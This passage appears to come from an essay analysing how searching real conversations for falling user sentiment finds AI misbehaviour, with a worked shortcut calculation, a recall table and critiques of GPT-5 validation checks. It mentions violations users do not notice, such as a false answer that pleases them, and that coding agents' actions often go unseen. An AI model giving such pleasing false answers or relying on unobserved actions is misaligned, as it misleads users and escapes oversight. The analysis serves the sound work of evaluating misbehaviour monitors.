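A search of this kind can put a shortcut into a dataset that contains only real conversations. Let s be the share of conversations with falling sentiment. If violations are twice as common in these as in the rest, the share of all violations that occur in them is:

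2s / (1 + s)

If s is 10%, this comes to 18%, so 82% of violations fall outside the search. Suppose a developer builds a test set with bad examples from the search and benign examples drawn at random from all traffic. Every bad example then contains an unhappy user, compared with about 10% of the benign ones. The table shows how a detector that flags any conversation with an unhappy user would perform.

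| Measure | Test set from the search | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.54 |

As with METR's keyword search in MALT, taking the benign examples from the same kind of conversation would remove this shortcut but would not recover the missing cases. Here, the missing cases are violations that users did not notice or mind, such as a false answer that pleased them. A random sample of all conversations could include them but would require much more reading.

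In one of two checks on the method, Sheahan reports that the search reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. This shows that the reasoning models pick up real differences. But complaints on social media also come from dissatisfied users, so the agreement does not show whether the search finds problems that users don't complain about.

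For the other check, OpenAI built a test set from production traffic and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 had a higher F1 on this set than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. If red-teaming supplied a larger share of the bad cases than of the benign ones, signs of red-teaming would help predict the label. The set also contains a higher proportion of problem cases than ordinary traffic, which raises F1.

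The search would probably work less well for coding agents that run for hours, because their users write few messages during a run and may not see what the agent did unless something breaks.
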